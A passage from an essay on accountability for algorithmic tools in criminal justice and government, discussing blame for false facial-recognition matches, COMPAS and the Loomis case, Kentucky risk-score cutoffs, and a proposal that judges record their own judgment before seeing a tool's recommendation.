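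Green gives a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have noticed that the match was clearly wrong, but the chief and the vendors had far more control over whether officers would keep receiving false matches.

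The Kentucky judges may have escaped blame by following a recommendation, but the Detroit detective got into trouble for following a match. One likely reason is that the judges could blame the legislature, which had publicly told them what to do with the score, while the detective had no higher authority to blame. A signature makes it easy to find someone to punish, but that person may have had little control over what went wrong.

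Green argues that oversight rules make this worse. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they generally depend on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, though the evidence on reviewers gives little reason to think they can. The promise of human review makes officials and the public comfortable with tools they would otherwise reject. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

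The survey is good evidence of what the policies require. The claim that these policies lead governments to adopt worse tools rests on examples, as does Elish's claim about blame. Well-chosen examples of accidents show that operators can be blamed for a system's faults, but not how often this happens.

### Putting the judgment on record

Suppose a court has a tool that recommends prison or probation, and the judge must write down her own choice before she sees the recommendation. Over 100 cases, the record might look like this:

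| Judge's first choice | Her final decision | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the tool's | Follows the tool | 60 |
| Different from the tool's | Follows the tool | 30 |
| Different from the tool's | Departs from the tool | 8 |
| Same as the tool's | Departs from the tool | 2 |

If the court kept only the final decisions, it would know that she followed the tool in 90 cases and departed from it in 10, but not whether she had agreed with the tool all along or given up her own opinion. The fuller record shows that she switched from her own choice to the tool's in 30 cases. If those cases tend to turn out badly, the people who chose the tool should have to explain why. She should have to explain any bad results in the eight cases where she kept her own choice against the tool's, though eight cases would be too few to prove much. The court couldn't learn from either record how the people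 she sent to prison would have done on probation.

Loomis's appeal would have been easier to settle if the judge had written down a sentence before opening the COMPAS report. An entry of "prison, six years" would have made believable his later claim that he would have imposed the same sentence without the report, while "probation" would have contradicted it.

Experiments support the narrower claim that comparing people's first judgments with their final answers reveals an algorithm's influence, which the final answers alone would not show. In Fogliato's study, the radiologists who judged first rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing the AI's answers, while in one of Agudo's criminal cases many people gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong assessment from the AI.

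A court or a bank would become more accountable only if somebody examined the records and had the power to act on them. Officials might then decide more carefully, and more unfair decisions might be overturned on appeal, but these experiments did not show either effect. The judge's first choice also shows what she thought but not why, so she would still have to add her reasons.

Abrahamson wanted Wisconsin judges to discuss on the record how strong and how relevant the risk tool was in each case. She argued that this would give appeal courts something to review and the public an explanation it could follow. Her proposal covers the reasons but not the timing, and a busy judge could satisfy it by reading the same paragraph every time.

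Officials may also adapt to the audit. By Albright's reasoning, a judge who departs from a recommendation risks more blame if something goes wrong, and a permanent record of her disagreement could increase that risk. She could protect herself by guessing the score and recording a judgment to match. Any judge can predict that a man with 12 arrests will probably score high, so she might write "prison" first even if she favored probation, and the record would wrongly show that she agreed with the recommendation.

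A court could reduce this temptation by having auditors review patterns across hundreds of cases rather than single decisions that ended badly. But it would then have to withhold first judgments from the people who most want them, such as a defendant preparing an appeal. A record that helps someone contest a sentence can also embarrass the judge who wrote it, and I see no design that fully avoids this conflict.

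### The people who choose the system

Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for use across the state in 2012. When the Loomis case was decided four years later, the state still hadn't completed a study of how well the program predicted crime among people in Wisconsin. The department could have done such a study, but the sentencing judge hardly could have, however carefully he read the file. The department could also have refused to buy a program whose formula it was not allowed to publish.

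Green would move the main responsibility to the institutions that use algorithms. Before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing. If it promises human oversight, it would need evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

This puts the duty on people who have the time, money and authority to test a system. Kentucky's cutoff for recommending lenient treatment shows how much such people can decide. About 90 percent of defendants fell below it, although judges had been releasing only 32 percent without money bail. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. The legislature had chosen a more lenient policy, and voters who disliked it knew the legislature was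 responsible.

Green argues that if officials don't trust a tool without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This standard could be too strict if it compares the tool with an ideal decision-maker, because the people who would decide without the tool may make even more mistakes. An agency should have to show that its system does better than those people, which requires judgments they made without seeing the system's answer. It could collect these judgments for a sample of cases during a trial, rather than for every case indefinitely.

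Public approval also does little to help a person whose own file is wrong. Even if a legislature chooses a sensible cutoff and tests the score thoroughly, a clerk can still enter another man's convictions into a defendant's file. The defendant then needs to see the entries and reach someone who can correct them before he goes to jail.
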